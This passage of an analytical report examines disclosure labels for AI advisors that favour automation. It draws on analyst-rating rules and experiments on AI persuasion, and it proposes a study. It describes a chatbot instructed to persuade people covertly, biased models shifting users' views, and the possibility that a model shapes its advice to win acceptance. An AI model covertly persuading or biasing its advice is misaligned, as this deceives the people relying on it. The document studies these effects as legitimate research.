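American regulators have already tried such a label on human advisors. Analysts at brokerage firms rate stocks as "buy", "hold" or "sell", and in the late 1990s they almost never said "sell". In May 2002 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved new rules proposed by the New York Stock Exchange and the National Association of Securities Dealers. The rules required every research report to give the percentage of the firm's ratings in each category, and the percentage of companies in each category that had recently been the firm's investment-banking clients. Each report also had to include a chart of the stock's price marked with the dates of the firm's ratings (SEC, *NASD and NYSE Rulemaking*, 2002).

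Investors therefore learned about a tendency, a stake and part of a track record from the same document. Some firms objected that these disclosures would cost a lot and help investors little. The SEC replied that the information would help investors decide how much to rely on a rating.

The percentages are only recommendation rates, but Barber, Lehavy and colleagues (2006), in *Buys, holds, and sells*, found that a firm's mix of ratings predicted how profitable its advice was. According to *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better* (2004), a University of Michigan press release on an earlier version of the paper, the researchers examined 438,000 recommendations from 463 firms. "Buy" advice from the firms that gave it least often beat "buy" advice from those that gave it most often by 0.50 percentage points a month, or about 6 points a year. For downgrades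 to "hold" or "sell", advice from the firms that gave "buy" advice most often did better, by 0.46 points a month.

The table of the two models shows the same pattern, with the leaning model's "yes" being weaker evidence and its "no" stronger evidence. But much of the period Barber and colleagues studied came before firms had to publish their percentages, so the result shows that the percentages contained useful information but doesn't show that investors used them.

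The firms' behaviour also changed, as these figures from the University of Michigan show.

| | "Buy" ratings | "Sell" ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Peak, around 2000 | 74% | 2% |
| Mid-2002 | 60% | 5% |
| End of 2002 | 45% | 14% |
| Mid-2003 | 42% | 17% |

By coincidence, the peak matches the leaning model's rate. If 40% of the shares had deserved a "buy", an investor could have been at most 54% confident in a "buy" rating at the peak and at most 95% confident by mid-2003.

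It's hard to say how much of this the rules caused. The share of "buy" ratings had been falling since mid-2000, along with the stock market. But the share fell by 14 percentage points in the two years before the requirement took effect and by 15 in the following six months, so publication probably had some effect. Regulators were also pursuing the largest banks over conflicts of interest, and ten of those banks settled in April 2003.

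In *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009) studied the rules and the settlement together. They found that optimistic ratings were rarer and more informative afterwards, while neutral and pessimistic ones were more common. Many firms also replaced a five-step rating scale with a three-step one. The "buy" ratings could have become more informative without better judgement, because a firm that relabels its weakest "buys" as "holds" improves the average quality of the remaining "buys" even if it learns nothing new about the companies.

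The working-paper version, Wang and Kadan's *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, looked at companies that had recently sold shares to the public. Before the rules, analysts were especially optimistic about companies whose share sales their own firm had handled. After the rules, that link disappeared, but analysts were still reluctant to rate the companies in the study pessimistically, and those with a business connection were the most reluctant. Readers can't detect this kind of remaining bias from a firm's overall percentages, because it affects only one group of companies.

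*Who Benefits from Analyst “Top Picks”?* reports that after the settlement, analysts also made heavy use of a "top pick" tag for their best ideas, which let them express enthusiasm that the three categories didn't capture. Top picks were more valuable to investors than ordinary "buys", even though the companies picked were more likely to be banking clients. Unlike ordinary investors, institutions could tell the good top picks from the bad.

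Language models also vary in how strongly they recommend things, and a label that counts only "yes" and "no" can hide useful information. Suppose the leaning model recommends the handover emphatically in 20 of the 40 good cases and 10 of the 60 bad ones. An emphatic recommendation then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the official's estimate from 40% to 67%, above her threshold. A milder recommendation, given in 18 good cases and 26 bad ones, raises it only to 41%.

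Ratings also depend on what else the analyst covers. Bhattacharya, Shon and Zhang (2019) found in *Rating on a Curve* that the best company in a strong group gets a lower rating than it otherwise would, and the worst company in a weak group gets a higher one. A model that reviews ten offices in one conversation might do the same. If so, a label based on single cases wouldn't describe its advice.

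Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter*, concluded from price and trading data that the market as a whole properly discounted the advice of conflicted analysts, even during the bubble of the late 1990s. Professional investors may be largely responsible. In a stock market, the best-informed readers of a disclosure can correct the price for everyone, but nobody does this for an official deciding benefit claims.

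### When the principal is unsure about the bias

The calculations so far assume that the official knows which model she has. Without a label, she might think it equally likely that she is using the balanced model or the leaning one. A "yes" then has a likelihood ratio of 87.5 / 40, or 2.19, and raises her estimate from 40% to 59%, just short of her threshold. She therefore keeps the caseworkers even when the balanced model recommends the handover, although its "yes" should raise her estimate to 73%. Her expected loss without the label is 80 per 100 cases with either model. With the label, it falls to 52 if the model is balanced and stays at 80 if it leans. The label reduces her expected loss by 14 on average, entirely because she can act on the balanced model's advice.

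Economists have studied a harder version of this problem, in which the advisor has a motive and anticipates the listener's reaction. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, assume that investors don't know whether an analyst's interests match their own. Any such doubt prevents the analyst from conveying everything he knows. Under certain conditions, an honest analyst can credibly deliver bad news but never good news, because an analyst who wants to push the share price up would also deliver good news but has no reason to fake bad news. Consistent with this, Blanes i Vidal (2003), in *Credibility and Cheap Talk of Securities Analysts*, found in earnings forecast data that investors react more strongly to bad news than to good, and that the difference grows with their suspicion of bias.

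Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, show that requiring advisors to reveal their bias can leave both sides worse off. Once the listener discounts a known bias, the advisor inflates his figures to compensate, and exact figures soon stop being informative. In their model, an advisor with a strong bias can sometimes communicate more precisely if the listener isn't sure of the bias.

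Disclosure can also change how a principal interprets silence. *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) models an expert who may say nothing because he knows nothing. A listener who knows that he favours high figures suspects that he is hiding a low one, so she chooses too low a figure if he is uninformed. Mandatory disclosure hurts her overall when his bias is small. An official could make the same mistake with an AI model known to favour automation. If it gives no recommendation, she may take that as a strong "no" when it simply lacked information. A label can prevent this by reporting how often the model gives no recommendation in good cases and in bad ones. If the rates are equal, she should keep her estimate at 40% when the model gives no recommendation.

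A known bias toward one option can also make a principal reject all the options on offer. Chung and Harbaugh tested a game in which an expert gains if the decision maker picks either of two options, like a salesperson whose customer can choose one of two products or buy nothing. When decision makers knew that the expert favoured one option, they partly discounted a recommendation for it and were more likely to choose neither. A ministry that learned its model favours one vendor might similarly buy no software and keep its caseworkers, even when that vendor's software would have been the better choice.

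How far these warnings apply to a language model depends on whether its advice changes when its lean is disclosed. If the advice stays the same, accurate information about the lean can't on average harm an official who reasons perfectly, since she could always ignore it. Li and Madarász's result depends on the advisor adapting its advice to the disclosure, as a language model might if its training rewarded advice that people accept.

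### What a usable label contains

The official needs some figures for this arithmetic, as well as details of how the tester measured the lean. The invented entries below are for the leaning model.

| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations when the option was right | 38 of 40 cases | Half of every likelihood ratio |
| Recommendations when it was wrong | 36 of 60 cases | The other half |
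| Emphatic recommendations | 20 of 40 right, 10 of 60 wrong | Telling a strong "yes" from a mild one |
| No clear recommendation | None in these 100 cases | Interpreting silence |
| Separate results by kind of case | Renewals, new claims, disputed claims | Finding the cases most like her own |
| Errors in numerical estimates | Average 6 points too high, spread 8, noise 5 | Deciding how much a correction will help |
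| Overlap with other models | Two named rivals made the same mistake in 30 of the 36 bad handovers | Judging what a second opinion adds |

The label should give counts as well as percentages, because the counts show how far to trust each figure. With counts of 38 of 40 and 36 of 60, the 95% confidence interval for the official's confidence after a "yes" runs from about 46% to 57%, entirely below her threshold. The interval after a "no" is wider, from 2% to 25%, because it depends on only two cases in which the model rejected a good handover.

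People who decide benefit claims shouldn't have to multiply odds, and the developer can do it for them. These are the results for the leaning model.

| Confidence before the advice | After a "yes" | After a "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 3% |
| 40% | 51% | 8% |
| 60% | 70% | 16% |
| 80% | 86% | 33% |

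## Whether people adjust when told that an AI is biased

An official who calculated the correction exactly would benefit from an accurate label, but people don't always act on what they read about an AI's faults. In some experiments a disclosure made no difference, and in one it halved the AI's influence. The effect depends largely on whether people learned that the advice came from an AI, that the AI might be wrong, which way it leaned, or how often it was right.

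### Learning that the advice comes from an AI

The simplest disclosure tells readers that an AI wrote the message. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants saw a label saying that an expert AI model had written the message, some saw a label saying that a human policy expert had written it, and the rest saw no label. The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by only 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), although 94.6% of the people who saw the label believed it.

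Professionals may respond similarly. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists thought less of identical advice when it was labeled as AI advice, but relied on it just as much and were equally accurate.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether labeling a chatbot as an AI changes how much it persuades people. They ran the experiment in late July 2026, a week before the EU began requiring chatbots to tell people that they are talking to an AI. Each of the 1,500 British participants discussed a policy with GPT-5.6 Terra, which had instructions to argue for the policy with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat.

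The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label falsely remembered seeing one. An official who consults a language model about housing benefit already knows that an AI is advising her, so this kind of label wouldn't give her a reason to change her mind.

### General warnings about errors and bias

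Warning people that an AI may be biased helps, but not necessarily enough. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which a total of 2,582 people wrote about public issues, many of them with a biased autocomplete tool. Dolan (2026) describes the details in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, the tool favoured standardised testing in education. On a five-point scale, people who used it ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote without it. The shift also occurred among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested text, and it was larger than the effect of reading the same arguments as a list.

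The second experiment, with 1,097 people, tested warnings. The researchers recorded participants' opinions weeks in advance, then had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Some participants read before writing that the tool was biased, and others learned it immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in their opinions. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that they had warned people "to be careful, that the AI is going to be (or was) biased". As he describes it, the warning didn't give the direction or size of the bias, so people had to work these out themselves. Most people who used the biased tool thought its suggestions were reasonable and balanced.

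The official can reject a recommendation to hand over the claims, but someone writing with an autocomplete tool has no single moment at which to reject its influence. Williams-Ceci suggested to Dolan that warnings might need to appear alongside the biased suggestions. The result applies most directly to an official who drafts her own memo about the handover with a model's help, because she may come to hold the opinion the memo expresses.

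General warnings have worked better when people could check the AI's answers. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease from the proportion of dark and light cells in images of tissue. An AI helped with the first 60 images but consistently made one type of error, either false alarms or missed cases. Participants then judged 25 more images alone. Without a warning, they tended to keep making the AI's type of error. A general message about possible errors and biases in AI reduced this tendency. In a further experiment, though, people who had the AI and the warning still made more errors than people who had never used the AI.

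The participants had a clear rule for judging each image, so a warning gave them a reason to apply it more carefully. The official has no such rule for deciding whether software should take over her caseworkers' decisions.

A warning can also make people reject good advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer difficult logic questions and estimate the number of beans in a jar, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o, some of which was wrong. One group saw a disclaimer, another saw the AI's uncertain words highlighted, and a third received advice that hinted at the answer without stating it. All three approaches reduced reliance on bad advice, but mostly by reducing reliance on advice in general. Only the disclaimer helped people tell good advice from bad, and it did so only on the logic questions.

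Bo and colleagues found that the warnings in this experiment did change behaviour, but people mostly became less trusting without becoming more discerning. That is the wrong response to a model whose "no" is more reliable than its "yes". *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, nevertheless treats the experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour.

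People who notice an AI's bias without being warned may still be influenced by it. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Americans discuss political topics and a city budget with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without telling them it might be biased. Democrats who used the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. About 54% of the people given a biased version recognised the bias, but the researchers found no sign that the bias influenced them less.

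People who said they knew more about AI than most were slightly less affected, mainly in one of the tests with Democrats. Neither comparison can establish cause, because Fisher and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to notice the bias or to know about AI. For example, some people might have noticed the bias because it was especially strong in their case, which would hide any benefit of noticing. The groups were also small.

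### Learning which way an AI leans

Disclosures that stated the direction of the bias had larger effects. In the chatbot experiment, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the AI label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, the method it would use and the order to hide its goal. Support for the policy rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. The estimated effect of this disclosure was in the same direction for all 60 policies. The researchers also withheld from the chatbot what each person had read, so it couldn't respond by arguing harder.

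Even so, half of the chatbot's influence remained when a notice said that it had been told to persuade people covertly. The experiment can't show which part of the notice mattered most, and the notice's effect may fade as people get used to such notices. These policy questions also had no correct answer to compare people's opinions with, so the smaller shift shows that people resisted the chatbot, but not that they judged better.

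In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied 2,144 Americans who each believed something that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to change their minds in a three-round conversation. Before the conversation, one group saw a blank screen. Another read that AI models have biases that AI companies try to correct, but not which direction the biases lean. The other two groups read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the political party they opposed, and one of these groups also saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

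On a scale from 0 to 4, belief in the mistaken claim fell by 1.20 points after the blank screen, 0.93 after the shorter message about the opposing party and 0.86 after the message with the photograph. The two partisan messages reduced ChatGPT's influence by 23% and 28%, significantly more than the notice that named no direction of bias. This is the most direct evidence that naming the direction matters, although Cain and Moore found no such advantage when the advice was a number.

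By the economists' standard, however, the warned participants did worse. Only 22% of those who saw the photograph fully abandoned the mistaken belief, compared with 34% of those who saw the blank screen. They argued more with ChatGPT, but its advice was sound. The warning also made them less willing to support politicians using AI to gather information on policy. Similarly, an official who is truthfully told that a model tends to favor delegation could reject its advice when delegating is right.

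*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) tested a disclosure much closer to a tendency label. In the study, 350 people predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from an AI that the researchers had trained to be biased against women. Some participants used an AI that considered gender directly, while others used one that relied on a *proxy*, a feature linked to gender, which here was whether the applicant had attended a women's college.

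After judging ten applicants, all participants read that the AI had predicted repayment for 60% of the men but only 40% of the women, and that approval rates for the disadvantaged group should be at least 80% of those for the advantaged group. Some participants who used the proxy version also saw a chart linking each college to gender. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

On its own, the disclosure didn't make decisions significantly fairer. Adding the chart led people to rate the proxy version as less fair, but they still didn't treat women more equally. Goyal and colleagues suggest that people may have lacked the information to decide which predictions to overturn. With five women and five men in each set, changing one of the AI's three negative predictions for women would have equalised the rates, but people couldn't tell from the disclosure which one to change. Some people saw no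 need to change any. One wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Patients who took a surgeon's admission of bias as a sign of expertise may have reasoned similarly.

Other participants saw an explanation of how much each feature had counted for or against the applicant in each prediction. These explanations initially made decisions less fair, apparently by making the biased predictions seem reasonable. For the proxy version, disclosing the bias then made decisions fairer, and accuracy fell by about one percentage point when people also saw the chart. But people who had both explanations and disclosure did no better than people who had neither.

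The experiment had no comparison group that continued without a disclosure, because everyone read about the bias after the first ten applicants. Each group had only 45 to 69 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

### Learning how often an AI is right

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) compared people who knew an AI advisor's accuracy with people who didn't. Participants read transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. They guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts, then saw the AI's guess for each one and could switch to it. The AI was right in 20%, 40% or 60% of cases, while random guessing would be right in 33%.

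| Advisor's accuracy | Final accuracy when people didn't know it | Final accuracy when people knew it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Worse than their own guesses | About the same as their own guesses |
| 40% | Slightly worse, possibly by chance | No better than their own guesses |
| 60% | Better than their own guesses | Better than their own guesses |

Knowing an advisor's accuracy made people rely less on the worst advisor, but no less on the best one. The researchers attribute the difference to expectations. People expected the AI to be more accurate than the two weaker advisors were, but about as accurate as the best one, so they learned more from the weaker advisors' true figures. A label may therefore matter most when a model is worse than its users assume. For example, an official who thinks a model's lean is 5 percentage points could learn from a label that it is 30.

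The wording of the same figure can also matter. In another experiment, Vicente and Matute told one group that their AI was wrong 20% of the time and another that it was right 80% of the time. The first wording did more to stop people from following wrong suggestions and adopting the AI's bias. Vicente and Matute also cite earlier work by Kim and Song, who found that people were less likely to accept an AI's recommendations with either wording than with no figure, and found no difference between the two wordings. It may still be safer to write on a tendency label that the model recommended 36 of 60 bad handovers than that it correctly rejected 24.

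### Why some statements work better than others

The experiments used different tasks and measures, so their effects aren't directly comparable, but setting them side by side rules out some simple explanations.

| What people learned | Direction given | Size given | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wrote the message or runs the chat | No | No | No detectable effect |
| The autocomplete tool is biased | Apparently not | Apparently not | No reduction in influence |
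| AI can make errors and be biased | No | No | People adopted less of the AI's bias |
| The AI is wrong 20% of the time | No | Yes | People followed fewer wrong suggestions |
| The advisor is right 20% of the time | No | Yes | Accuracy returned to people's own level |
| ChatGPT leans toward the opposing party | Yes | No | 23% to 28% less influence |
| The chatbot has instructions to argue for this policy | Yes | No | About half the influence |
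| The AI approves 60% of men and 40% of women | Yes | Yes | No fairer decisions without explanations |

Telling people both the direction and the size of the AI's bias wasn't enough in the loan experiment, so a more complete disclosure doesn't necessarily work better. Disclosures also differ in whether they help people judge the particular answer in front of them. People who know that a chatbot has been told to argue for a policy can discount everything it says for that policy, but if they know that an AI rejects too many women, they still can't tell which rejections are mistakes.

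Answering before seeing the advice also seems to help. In the game-show experiment, people had already written down a guess, so they could keep it when they learned that the advisor was poor. In the loan experiment, people saw the AI's prediction together with the applicant's details, without first making their own. But answering first isn't enough, because participants in the experiment by Bo and colleagues also did so, and most of the interventions still didn't help them choose well between their answer and the AI's. The disclaimer, unlike the accuracy figure, didn't indicate how good the advice was.

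It may also matter whether people see an opponent behind the bias. The two statements that gave only the direction of the bias concerned a covert persuasion campaign and a political party people disliked. A lean toward delegation may have neither behind it, which makes it more like the bias in the loan experiment. The shorter message about ChatGPT suggests that deliberate manipulation isn't essential, since it attributed the bias only to the training data, but it still told people that the data favoured their political opponents. An official who reads that a model has learned from business writing to favour automation has less reason to resist.

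None of these comparisons isolated the effect of feedback, which is telling people after each decision whether the AI was right. In the coin experiment, feedback over three rounds did little to help the estimators. A ministry that hands over its claims may wait years for any feedback.

### An experiment on a lean toward delegation

None of these experiments told people how far an AI advisor leans toward recommending AI, and possibly no published experiment has. Such an experiment could use the housing-benefit decision. Public officials would read short files on proposed handovers, see an AI's advice and decide whether to go ahead. The researchers would write each file to have a correct answer and fix the advice in advance so that everyone sees the same advice. The AI would have the leaning model's record.

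Each participant would be in one of five groups.

| Group | What participants read about the AI |
|---|---|
| No label | Nothing |
| General warning | It may be biased |
| Direction | It recommends handovers more often than it should |
| Record | It recommended 38 of 40 good handovers and 36 of 60 bad ones |
| Interpretation | Its "yes" is weak evidence, but take its "no" seriously |

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) recommends that such descriptions be short, cover the behaviour that matters most, and tell people both when to rely on an AI and how to override it. Only the last label comes close to meeting all of these recommendations. Half of each group would also write down their own estimate before seeing the advice, to test whether a label is more effective when people already have an alternative to the AI's answer. A further group could receive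 the same advice from a consultant who discloses a commission, to show whether people discount advice differently when the adviser has a financial interest rather than a systematic tendency.

The files would need to include both weak and strong proposals. Suppose a handover is right for 40% of the weak proposals and 80% of the strong ones, and participants can tell the two kinds apart. As before, a wrong handover does 3 units of harm and a missed one does 2. An official who adjusts perfectly will keep the caseworkers for every weak proposal, because a "yes" from the AI isn't enough evidence to change her mind. She will follow the AI on strong proposals, where a "no" is enough evidence for her to decide against a handover.

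The table compares her with an official who follows all the advice and one who ignores it and approves every strong proposal and rejects every weak one.

| How the official responds | Loss per 100 weak proposals | Loss per 100 strong proposals | Average loss | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows all the advice | 112 | 44 | 78 | 100% |
| Ignores all the advice | 80 | 60 | 70 | 57% |
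| Adjusts perfectly | 80 | 44 | 62 | 63% |

The main outcome should be the average loss. Many studies of reliance count how often people agree with the AI, but that count would barely distinguish the second official from the third. The researchers should also report how often participants approve a strong proposal after the AI has said "no". If a label makes this more common, people have learned from it to distrust the AI in general.

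A second measure would be the participants' threshold for approving a handover. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that AI recommendations made people more willing to say yes even when their performance stayed the same, and that experts were as susceptible as novices. An official could therefore come to favor automation more often while getting the same number of decisions right.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose a label reduced the share of people who follow a "yes" on a weak proposal from 60% to 50%. If each person made one such decision, the experiment would need about 385 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. It would need fewer if each person judged several proposals. To conclude that a label doesn't also make people ignore a sound "no", the researchers would have to decide beforehand how small a change counts as negligible,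 as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did for the AI label. They should also bring participants back after a few weeks, since an official who uses the model every day will see its label many times.
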